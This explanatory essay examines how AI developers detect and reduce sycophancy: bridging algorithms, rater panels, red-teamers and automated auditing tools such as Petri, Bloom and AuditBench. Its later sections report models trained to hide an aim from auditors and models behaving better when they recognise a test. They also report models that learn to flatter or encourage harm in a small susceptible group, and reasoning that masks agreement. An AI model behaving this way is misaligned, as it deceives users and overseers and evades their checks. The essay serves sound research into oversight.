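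Measuring differences between users also removes some of a judge's bias. If a judge places every answer one point too far to the left, the gap between the tenant's and the landlord's answers stays the same. The gap shrinks only if the judge misjudges the two answers differently, for example by treating a left-wing slant as neutral while recognising a right-wing one.

Outside researchers could provide a stronger check, but they need access to conversations. In spring 2026, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. Their contracts allowed them to publish findings inconvenient for the company. None of the studies was mainly about sycophancy, but the Oxford team's early results suggest that users were more positive when Claude was warm and pushed back when it refused or disagreed.

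To protect privacy, the researchers never saw the conversations. They wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers received only categories and percentages. Anthropic says that mistakes are "hard to catch" because nobody can compare Claude's answers with what the users wrote. The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats they could read. Some questions worked well there but produced misleading categories when Claude applied them to conversations with its own users.

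## Combining ratings from people who disagree

A developer can collect ratings from people who usually disagree and give the most credit to answers that both sides like, an approach researchers call bridging. Suppose a tenant who supports rent control and a landlord who opposes it both rate an answer about the policy highly. The answer is unlikely to have flattered both of their opinions, so their ratings probably depend more on its quality.

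The best-known example is Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter). Users write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. Originally, a note qualified for display if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful, so one political side could get a note displayed if it made up a large enough majority of the raters. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the bridging algorithm that the company switched to in February 2022. Meta first built its own notes system on X's code, according to its *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025).

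### How the algorithm separates helpfulness from fit

The algorithm counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It predicts each rating by adding four terms:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's general helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

This is a fuller version of the earlier formula, rating = quality + *b* × match. General helpfulness corresponds to quality, and the last term to the bonus for a match. Viewpoints can be positive or negative, so the last term raises the predicted rating when the rater and the note are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.

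The algorithm searches for the set of numbers that best reproduces all the ratings at once, and people who rate the same notes alike end up with similar viewpoints. It uses no information about anyone's politics. But when Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, fitted a version of the model with two kinds of viewpoint to 212.9 million ratings, the main one corresponded to the political left and right.

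Suppose three tenants and one landlord rate two notes about rent control. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each tenant's viewpoint be +1, the landlord's be −1, and the overall mean and everyone's leniency be 0.

| | Tenant 1 | Tenant 2 | Tenant 3 | Landlord | Plain approval | Note's viewpoint | General helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% | +0.50 | 0.50 |
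| Note B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 75% | −0.17 | 0.83 |

For Note A, helpfulness plus viewpoint must equal the tenants' average rating of 1, and helpfulness minus viewpoint must equal the landlord's rating of 0, so helpfulness and viewpoint are both 0.5. For Note B, the tenants' average is 0.67 and the landlord's rating is 1, which gives a helpfulness of 0.83. A majority vote can't separate the two notes, but the algorithm scores Note B higher.

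In this simple case, general helpfulness is the average of the two camps' approval rates, so the landlord's one vote counts as much as the three tenants' votes combined. If each camp had two raters, the score would equal the overall approval rate. This weighting matters most when one camp supplies most of the ratings.

If the landlord never votes and all three tenants approve of Note A, helpfulness and viewpoint must add up to about 1, but any split between them fits the ratings. The tenant faced the same problem earlier, when her rating of 7 could have been 5 + 2 or 7 + 0. The algorithm chooses the split with the smallest penalty, which is 0.15 times the square of helpfulness plus 0.03 times the square of viewpoint. Here that split is 0.17 for helpfulness and 0.83 for viewpoint. The algorithm therefore attributes one-sided approval mostly to viewpoint until somebody on the other side also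 approves.

In the 2022 version, the whole procedure had four steps:

1. Drop notes with fewer than five ratings and raters who have rated fewer than ten notes.
2. Fit the formula and label each note provisionally. A helpfulness score of at least 0.40 makes a note "helpful", a score of −0.08 or less makes it "not helpful", and anything in between means it needs more ratings.
3. Remove raters if fewer than 66% of their early ratings matched these labels, or if their own notes scored badly. This removed roughly half the raters.
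4. Fit the formula again without them and assign the final labels.

X has since added more models and a rule that excludes notes with a strong viewpoint, even if their helpfulness score is high enough. It publishes about 11% of notes.

### Whether bridging picks better notes

Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, tested the bridging algorithm by showing Twitter users misleading posts with or without a note. In December 2021, notes chosen by bridging made people 41% less likely to agree with a post, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. Republicans found the bridging notes about 10 percentage points more helpful than the others, and Democrats about 3 points.

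However, the researchers also used this survey to choose among several algorithms, which tends to make the chosen one look better than it is. In a new survey in April 2022, the reduction was 26%. The new survey included notes that scored too low for display, which may explain part of the drop, and it didn't retest the 84% rule.

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared notes from before and after the switch. Ten independent evaluators rated 80 notes from each period and scored the later ones higher on average, but the difference could be due to chance. There was a clearer change in the raters, who divided less neatly into two opposing camps even though the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%.

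A banner had told contributors that a majority would no longer decide a note's status, so some may have stopped voting by party because it no longer worked. The pattern also held among people who were active in both periods. But other things on the platform changed at the same time, and Bertani and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the algorithm caused the pattern. If it did, bridging may reduce the bias in people's ratings as well as correct for it.

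### From public notes to private answers

Bridging can work for AI-written text if many people see it. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports that in a field test on X, raters on the left, on the right and in between all gave AI-written notes more positive ratings than human-written ones.

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes using such ratings for training. A reward model would predict how different types of people would rate a note, and the developer would use the note's general helpfulness, calculated from these predictions, as the reward. The proposal concerns notes, but a developer could in principle reward an assistant's answers the same way.

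The main obstacle is that usually only one person sees a tailored answer. The tenant may give hers a thumbs-up, but the landlord never sees it, so the developer can't tell from her vote whether she liked its quality or its slant. The developer has to ask other people to rate it. Suppose the assistant gives the tenant an answer like Note A and gives the landlord one with the opposite slant. Each would rate their own answer 1, but a panel split evenly between the two sides would give both answers about 0.5. A balanced answer that most people on both sides accept would then score higher, so the assistant would no longer be rewarded for tailoring.

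The panel also has to see the answers users actually received. If the developer generates new answers for the panel without the tenant's stored profile, the assistant has nothing to tailor them to, and the panel will approve answers she would never have received. But showing strangers the real answers may reveal private details about her.

Researchers can feasibly recruit people from opposing groups. In Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared anonymised answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. So Democrats could recognise a slant towards their own side, at least when they compared two answers and were asked about slant. This counts against the strong claim that people cannot see slant towards their own group,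 although people who notice a slant may still not mark an answer down for it.

However, party membership is a crude way to choose a panel. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate AI answers to prompts about gender. Conservatives found the answers more emotionally aware than liberals did, and men found them less toxic than women did. But people within each group also disagreed a lot. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement about toxicity was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. Community Notes avoids this problem because it uses the ratings to infer who disagrees with whom, but it needs a long record of each person's ratings.

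A company could also use the same mathematics to tailor answers. Andreou and Sirivianos point out that recommender systems, which choose what to show each user, use the viewpoint term to find the items closest to that user. If a developer ranked answers by that term instead of by general helpfulness, the tenant would get Note A.

### When each model learns from its own audience

Bridging needs ratings from both camps, but each company may get ratings mostly from one side if people choose assistants by their politics. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) examines where this could lead. It draws on an experiment with 1,884 Americans in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. Politics predicted people's choices even when they earned money for accurate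 answers.

The researchers then trained pairs of identical open models on simulated feedback. One copy learned from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from the reverse. Each simulated user preferred the answer most popular with their party in Pew's surveys. The researchers tested the models on 160 new questions on which the parties differed widely.

Over five runs, the two copies chose different answers to an average of 12.1% of the questions for Mistral-7B, 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 40.9% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. In every run, the answers from the copy with the mostly Democratic audience were, on average, more popular with Democrats than the other copy's answers.

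Törnberg and colleagues made the audiences deliberately extreme, and their simulated users always followed their party's position. With gentler training, the copies differed on only 3.1% of questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral. The experiment shows that sorted audiences can make models diverge, but it doesn't measure how much they have done so in commercial products. In a further simulation of 5,000 users choosing among four models, small initial differences grew only if users gave enough weight to political fit and models responded strongly enough to feedback.

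Törnberg and colleagues also tested a remedy: replacing some or all of each audience's feedback with feedback pooled from the whole population. Two copies of the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B disagreed on 31.9% of questions with no pooling, 16.9% with half the feedback pooled, and 3.8% with all of it pooled. The researchers ran each condition only once, and some convergence was inevitable because fully pooled models learn from the same population. The 3.8% is a rough guide to how much two copies differ by chance.

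Pooling in this sense differs from bridging because it counts every vote equally, so it would give Notes A and B the same 75%. If one party is larger, pooled feedback could pull both models towards its views. The models would then agree with each other but share a group slant.

A single model trained on pooled ratings can also learn to tailor its answers to each group. In an exploratory test, Törnberg and colleagues trained one model of each family on an equal mixture of both parties' preferences, with each example stating the user's party. Mistral-7B then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about 19% to 24% of new questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B did so for 3% to 4%, and GPT-OSS gave less consistent results.

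Mistral's two copies differed least when trained on separate audiences, yet Mistral tailored its answers most when it was told the user's party. Qwen showed the opposite pattern. Each model family had only one run, so this contrast may not replicate, but it suggests that a model can adapt to a divided public either through training on one audience or by tailoring its answers to each user. A developer could therefore pool all its feedback, find no overall lean in an audit that averages over users, and still have an assistant that agrees with users of each party.

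Bridging addresses this more directly, since a mixed panel would mark down both tailored answers. Törnberg and colleagues didn't test that, so we don't know how well it would work in training.

### Flattery that both sides like

If an answer pleases everyone, the algorithm counts all of its appeal as general helpfulness. Suppose an assistant tells a first-time novelist that her weak manuscript is ready for a publisher, and all four raters in the example approve. The answer gets a viewpoint score of 0 and the highest possible helpfulness score, 1. Bridging would then reward flattery that every rater likes more than an honest opinion that one rater found harsh.

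How serious this problem is depends on whether the raters wrote the books being discussed. Novelists who rate answers about their own manuscripts all have the same reason to like praise, whatever their politics. Strangers rating answers about someone else's manuscript don't have that reason and may notice that the praise is undeserved, but a panel of strangers who all voted the same way would do just as well. Strangers might also reward the assistant for being kind, particularly if they rate the reply without reading the book.

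Li, De and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for high scores might learn to write notes that seem neutral and persuasive but are wrong, which they call "helpfulness hacking". It might also learn a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. They suggest rewarding some variety as well, which could make the notes less bland but wouldn't make them more accurate.

### True answers that divide people

Bridging can also mark down a true answer because one side dislikes it. Suppose Note A is false and a third note corrects it. The three tenants reject the correction and the landlord approves it, so its plain approval is 25%. Its general helpfulness is 0.5, the average of 0 and 1. Bridging is fairer to the correction than a majority vote, in which the false note would win 75% to 25%. But bridging gives both notes the same score, and a vague answer with the same ratings as Note B would score higher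 than either.

Community Notes leaves many accurate notes unpublished. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that users never saw 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election. Some of these notes may have gone unpublished because too few people rated them, rather than because too many opposed them.

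Simulations suggest that scarce ratings are a large part of the problem. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's algorithm on invented notes whose true helpfulness they knew. When every rater rated every note and neither raters nor notes were polarised, the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished. When ratings were as sparse as on X, it left more than 40% unpublished, even though all the raters were honest. The two simulations also differed in some other settings. Still, a developer with a paid panel could at least make sure that every answer gets enough ratings.

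More ratings won't help if the algorithm models the disagreement incorrectly. X's models each place people on a single scale of viewpoints, but Andreou and Sirivianos found a second scale, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

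Some of the unpublished notes may have been worse. But the algorithm doesn't record whether raters trust institutions, so it can't score a note higher because people on both sides of that divide agree on it. Assistants answer questions about medicine, religion and child-rearing as well as politics, so a panel balanced only by party could miss many of the divisions that matter.

### Who does the rating

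The score for general helpfulness includes every bias that all the raters share. Cotra's imagined evaluators for the medieval Church could have disagreed strongly about other things and still all rejected the claim that the Earth moves. Bridging would have treated their agreement as a sign of quality.

The choice of raters can change which answers win. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that on Chatbot Arena, the preference for more agreeable answers was 16.3 percentage points when the stakes were high and 7.8 when they were low. Among the crowdworkers in another collection, it fell from 12.5 points at low stakes to 2.9 at high stakes. In the collection from five countries, it stayed under 2 points. These groups rated different conversations under different instructions, so differences between the raters may not explain the whole gap.

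Developers must also decide which groups to include and how much weight to give each. Törnberg and colleagues similarly point out that pooling leaves open whose preferences define the shared target. For a question of taste, such as whether sonnets are better than free verse, there may be no reason to want a shared target.

Even with a well-chosen panel, the algorithm gives little extra weight to the people who judge best. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that, after allowing for viewpoint, the algorithm gives all remaining raters equal influence. It does remove people who often depart from the consensus, which gives some protection against careless and hostile raters. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, this filter failed once about 12% of raters consistently voted down helpful notes, because their votes had begun to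 shift the consensus. The filter can also remove people who are right. If most raters enjoy a certain kind of flattery, someone who keeps marking it down will disagree with the consensus as often as a careless rater does, and the algorithm may discard her ratings.

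## Testers who are set to look for flattery

An algorithm that seeks consensus would flag a rater as careless if she kept marking down answers that everyone else enjoys. But a developer could hire her to do this as a red-teamer, a person or program given the task of finding a model's faults.

Being paid to find flattery can change what a person wants from an answer. When a tenant who supports rent control asks an AI whether the policy works, an answer that agrees with her seems to give her what she wanted. If an AI developer pays her for each slanted answer she finds, she earns nothing from that same answer unless she finds something wrong with it. People usually examine unwelcome arguments more closely than welcome ones, and the pay gives her a reason to examine both.

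Paying a tester to look for flattery doesn't change her beliefs. She could still fail to notice that an answer left out the studies of owners who took flats off the market, unless she already knew about them. The landlord would notice at once, without being paid, because he would have started with those studies.

A tester with access to the training data or the model's internal calculations can look for the cause of the slant, such as ratings that rewarded agreement, even if she likes the answer. A developer's employees probably have the access and the motive to look, but share many of their colleagues' beliefs. Outside critics are more likely to have different beliefs, but often they can only chat with the model.

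### Playing an opponent and being one

The easiest way to get a different point of view is to ask testers to pretend to hold one. For example, a developer could ask a tester who supports rent control to play a landlord for an afternoon. Psychologists have studied a similar substitution by comparing people who really disagree with a group to devil's advocates, who are assigned to argue against it.

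*How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), a first-person account, describes two such experiments. In the first, participants sat behind partitions in groups of four and discussed by computer how much an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. They all favoured a low sum. The messages they saw from the rest of the group were written in advance. In some groups, one member argued for a high sum, either as her own opinion or because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Her arguments were the same in both cases.

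Participants who had faced a real dissenter later listed thoughts on both sides of the question, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in support of their own position. The devil's advocate exercise seems to have helped them convince themselves.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a devil's advocate's own opinion made a difference. Some groups didn't know her opinion, some knew that she disagreed with what she was arguing, and some knew that she agreed with it. The participants then proposed solutions to a management problem. Groups with a real dissenter did better than groups with any of the three advocates. Even the advocate who agreed with what she argued was less effective than the real dissenter, and they differed only in that she had been asked to argue.

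These experiments measured the effect on listeners. The arguments were scripted, so the role-players had no chance to find better or worse ones. The results suggest that when a tester imitates someone with different politics, her colleagues may not take her report seriously if they know the landlord was only a role. Sincere objections can also be overruled, as when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' doubts.

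Whether an imitator also finds fewer faults probably depends on the stage of the test. She can often draw out a tailored answer with a one-line label. But she may struggle to judge what a landlord would find missing from it, because she may know only the arguments that tenants attribute to landlords. A developer could therefore let anyone write the prompts but have real landlords judge the answers.

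Devil's advocates may be more useful where people already disagree. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, formed three-person groups whose members either agreed or disagreed about how to divide money between two options. Assigning a devil's advocate reduced the tendency to persist with a losing choice in the groups that disagreed. This suggests that a developer should assign the role in a team that already has real disagreements, rather than use it as a substitute for them.

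More thorough preparation might also help. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes a firm whose staff choose a stock and then spend several days writing about why the choice is wrong. She compares the effect to real dissent, but this is her judgment of one firm, not an experimental result.

### Finding bias in fair answers

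Real opponents make the reverse mistake of seeing slant in fair answers. Partisans tend to see hostile bias in balanced news coverage, and a landlord who is paid to find slant has a second reason to see it. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are slanted towards tenants, and he objects to 18 of them but also to 24 of the 80 fair ones. More than half of his 42 complaints are then wrong.

The complaints can still be useful, because the developer can check each one by posing as a landlord and asking the same question. If the answer doesn't change, somebody still has to compare it with the research, because the assistant may favor one side no matter who asks.

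A tester's suspicion can also influence the model. *Petri, Bloom and sycophantic guilt*, a post about two automated testing tools, reports that a model may admit to wrongdoing when the user implies it is guilty, even if it did nothing wrong. A sycophantic model agrees with the accusation as it would with any other opinion the user states. So if a tester asks an assistant whether it was flattering her and it says yes, she learns little.

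### Searching for a hidden aim

To measure how well testers find faults, researchers need a model with a known fault. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to please the biases of reward models and to conceal that aim. Reward models stand in for human raters, so the model was flattering the rater, which a user would have little chance of recognising. Four teams who didn't know the aim searched for it with auditing tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

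Four teams are too few to show which tools matter. People can't play the game again once they know the answer, but AI agents can because each run starts afresh. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which help researchers read a model's internal calculations. In one example, the agent guessed from these calculations that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by chatting with the model.

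A single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts and often fixed on an early guess. The success rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings. Searching the training data and reading the model's internal calculations were key to success, which supports giving testers access to both. But Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agents, so the agents may do worse on models that weren't used to develop them.

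### Guessing which user to imitate

*AuditBench* extends the game to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and further training not to confess it. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI investigator examine each model 16 times. The investigator could make ten guesses per attempt and needed only one to be right, which is a generous standard.

Three of the behaviours correspond closely to kinds of sycophancy:

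| Hidden behaviour | Found through ordinary chat | Found with the most helpful tool reported |
|---|---|---|
| Flatters every user | Reliably | No extra tool needed |
| Defers to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 attempts | 41 of 64, with records of longer test conversations |
| Gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers | Rarely | 29 of 32, with user sampling |

The last of these is tailored flattery, and the investigator seldom posed as an Anthropic researcher. User sampling solved this by having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training had included such users. The investigator then posed as one and saw that the model answered differently.

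None of the tools that read the model's internal calculations helped with this behaviour, so testers who have access to those calculations still need to know which users to compare. A tester who compares liberals with conservatives won't discover that an assistant flatters only nurses. User sampling can suggest which users to try, but it requires control over the format of the conversation, which chat apps don't normally give their users.

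The 29 out of 32 result comes from models given the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. On the hardest set of models, the investigator succeeded in only 22% of attempts across all 14 behaviours, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour through narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than flattery that develops during ordinary training.

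### Programs that play many users

A human tester can imitate only a few users in a day. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates the work with three models: an auditor, a target and a judge. A researcher writes a short description of a scenario. The auditor invents the user, writes the target's standing instructions and talks to the target for up to 30 turns. If the target resists, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try something else. The judge then scores the transcript.

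For the first release of Petri, Anthropic defined sycophancy to include putting agreement before accuracy and giving excessive praise or validation. The current version, documented in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, scores "unprompted sycophancy" from 1 to 10, meaning sycophancy that the target model starts on its own. If the user fishes for a compliment and gets one, the judge might not count it.

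The first tests ran 14 models through 111 scenarios. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average sycophancy score, about 0.007, and Claude Opus 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest, just under 0.04. A model could have a low average and still flatter often in scenarios that invite it. If only a tenth of the scenarios invited flattery, a model that got the maximum score in 40% of those and zero everywhere else would average 0.04. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models.

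Petri 2.0 has 181 scenarios. Two auditor models ran each one, and three judge models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored every transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic passed development of the tool to an independent nonprofit in May 2026. Anthropic hopes this will make the tool's results more credible. It may, but a nonprofit that uses commercial models as auditors and judges still inherits their biases.

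Petri is better at finding flattery than at measuring how common it is, because the auditor can rewind and try again. A companion tool generates many scenarios about one chosen behaviour and runs them without rewinding. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used it in *Bloom* to compare 16 models on behaviours including delusional sycophancy, in which a model goes along with a user's delusions. They also labelled 40 transcripts by hand, and the scores from their best judge model, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with their own.

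The agreement is close, but there were only about three transcripts for each of the 12 behaviours, so it is weak evidence about sycophancy in particular. The people who labelled the transcripts had also refined the judge's instructions, so they and the judge may overlook the same kinds of flattery.

Automated testers can share a cultural slant, much as human testers do. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write political questions, Grok 4 wrote more Democratic-leaning questions than the others did, and GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones. An audit that relied on GPT-5's questions would give an assistant few chances to flatter a partisan.

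Another of their tests shows how testers can miss a fault shared by every model they compare. They instructed models to behave oddly in ten different ways, and Bloom distinguished nine of these from the ordinary versions. It couldn't distinguish the one told to promote itself, because the ordinary model promoted itself about as much. The researchers found this by reading the transcripts.

The choice of scenarios also affects what testers look for. In *AuditBench*, Petri's transcripts helped the investigator recognise deference to users, but lowered its success rate across all behaviours from 35.5% to 30.9%. Most of the scenarios were about high-stakes sabotage, and the investigator spent much of its effort pursuing ideas from them. When the transcripts described a model that grew increasingly peppy, the investigator mistook this for sycophancy.

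### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. Anthropic reduced this problem in Petri 2.0 by rewriting scenarios and adding a program that returns implausible messages to the auditor for revision. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models recognised tests by a median of 47%. The researchers worked mainly from cases where a model's output mentioned being tested, so they know less about recognition that doesn't appear in the output.

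Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used a stricter measure. They showed a judge model one transcript from a Petri coding test and one from real use, and asked which was the test. The judge picked the wrong one in only 4.6% of comparisons, while guessing at random would give 50%. Giving the auditor real code and real system instructions raised the figure to 32.8%.

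A model that can recognise a test won't necessarily behave differently in it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the coding tasks about as often in the more realistic tests as in the less realistic ones. But Kissane and colleagues didn't measure flattery, and their attempts to make chat tests more realistic failed. Later work in *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* tripled Petri's score on the same kind of comparison, partly by placing the target inside real coding software.

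Tests for flattery should be easier to disguise than tests for sabotage, because they can use ordinary questions, such as a tenant asking about rent control. The tenant's history with the assistant is harder to fake. An invented user with no past conversations may look like a test, and gives the assistant little to tailor its answer to.

### Flattery aimed at a small minority

Testers can miss flattery if only a few people receive it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one experiment, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. Most rewarded sound advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage that 2% and give the others sound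 advice.

The model recognised these users by their background descriptions, which hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The effect also appeared when the descriptions included nothing about gullibility. In a separate experiment, all the users asked political questions and rewarded agreement. The model inferred each user's opinion from the question and learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was.

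After training with the 2%, the model scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy. If testers imitated users drawn at random, 50 of them would have a 36% chance of missing the targeted group (0.98⁵⁰), and 149 would have a 95% chance of including someone from it. If the model also misbehaved on only one question in ten, testers would need about 1,500 conversations for the same chance of seeing it happen. They would never see it if every tester came across as confident and independent, however many conversations they had.

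A developer can do better by inspecting the conversations it trained on. Williams and colleagues found that a judge model could recognise the harmful answers in the therapy and political conversations when it saw examples like those used in training. The judge was less reliable with subtler manipulation, such as when a chatbot that couldn't complete a booking talked the user out of the trip. Outside testers don't have those conversations, so they would first have to guess what a susceptible user looks like.

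Williams and colleagues simulated the users in these experiments and chose situations in which they expected trouble. The results show that training on user approval can teach a model to flatter a small group of users, but not that any commercial assistant has learned to do this. The results also explain why paid raters might not encounter such flattery. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what pleases raters in general, whereas a user's messages and stored profile give it information about that user.

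### Reasoning that covers for agreement

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so testers can inspect the reasoning as well as the answer. Writing it out also tends to reduce sycophancy. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six models about 6,000 questions. Roughly half had a correct answer, and the rest were about matters such as moral dilemmas and social attitudes. The prompt suggested an answer, either as the user's own guess or as the opinion of a Stanford professor. The table shows how often models switched to the wrong answer suggested on factual questions they had answered correctly without a suggestion.

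| Model | User's guess, direct answer | User's guess, with reasoning | Professor, direct answer | Professor, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 17% | 16% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 14% | 50% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 24% | 77% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 25% | 51% | 18% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 1% | 22% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38% | 8% | 84% | 21% |

Reasoning helped every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All six models are old, so the benefit may be larger or smaller in current ones. The models were also more sycophantic on questions with no correct answer, where reasoning has less to check their responses against.

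When a model did give in, its reasoning could make the answer look better supported than it was. On factual questions, the reasoning most often supported a different answer, or none, and the model then switched to the suggested one. Sometimes the model made a calculation error or invented a fact that led to the suggested answer. A tester can catch many of these cases by checking whether the last step follows from the others.

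On questions without a correct answer, the usual sign of flattery was that the model listed the advantages of the option suggested in the prompt and left out the drawbacks. Every statement in such a one-sided argument can be true. The length, vocabulary and emotional tone of the reasoning hardly changed when the prompt contained a suggestion, so testers who look for gushing language would miss the flattery.

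A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show why it gave an answer either. Feng and colleagues found that when reasoning led a model away from the suggested answer, the text usually didn't mention the suggestion. In Williams and colleagues' experiments with susceptible users, models used their private notes to justify harmful encouragement as good for the user. A judge that trusts those notes could mark the harmful answer as caring.
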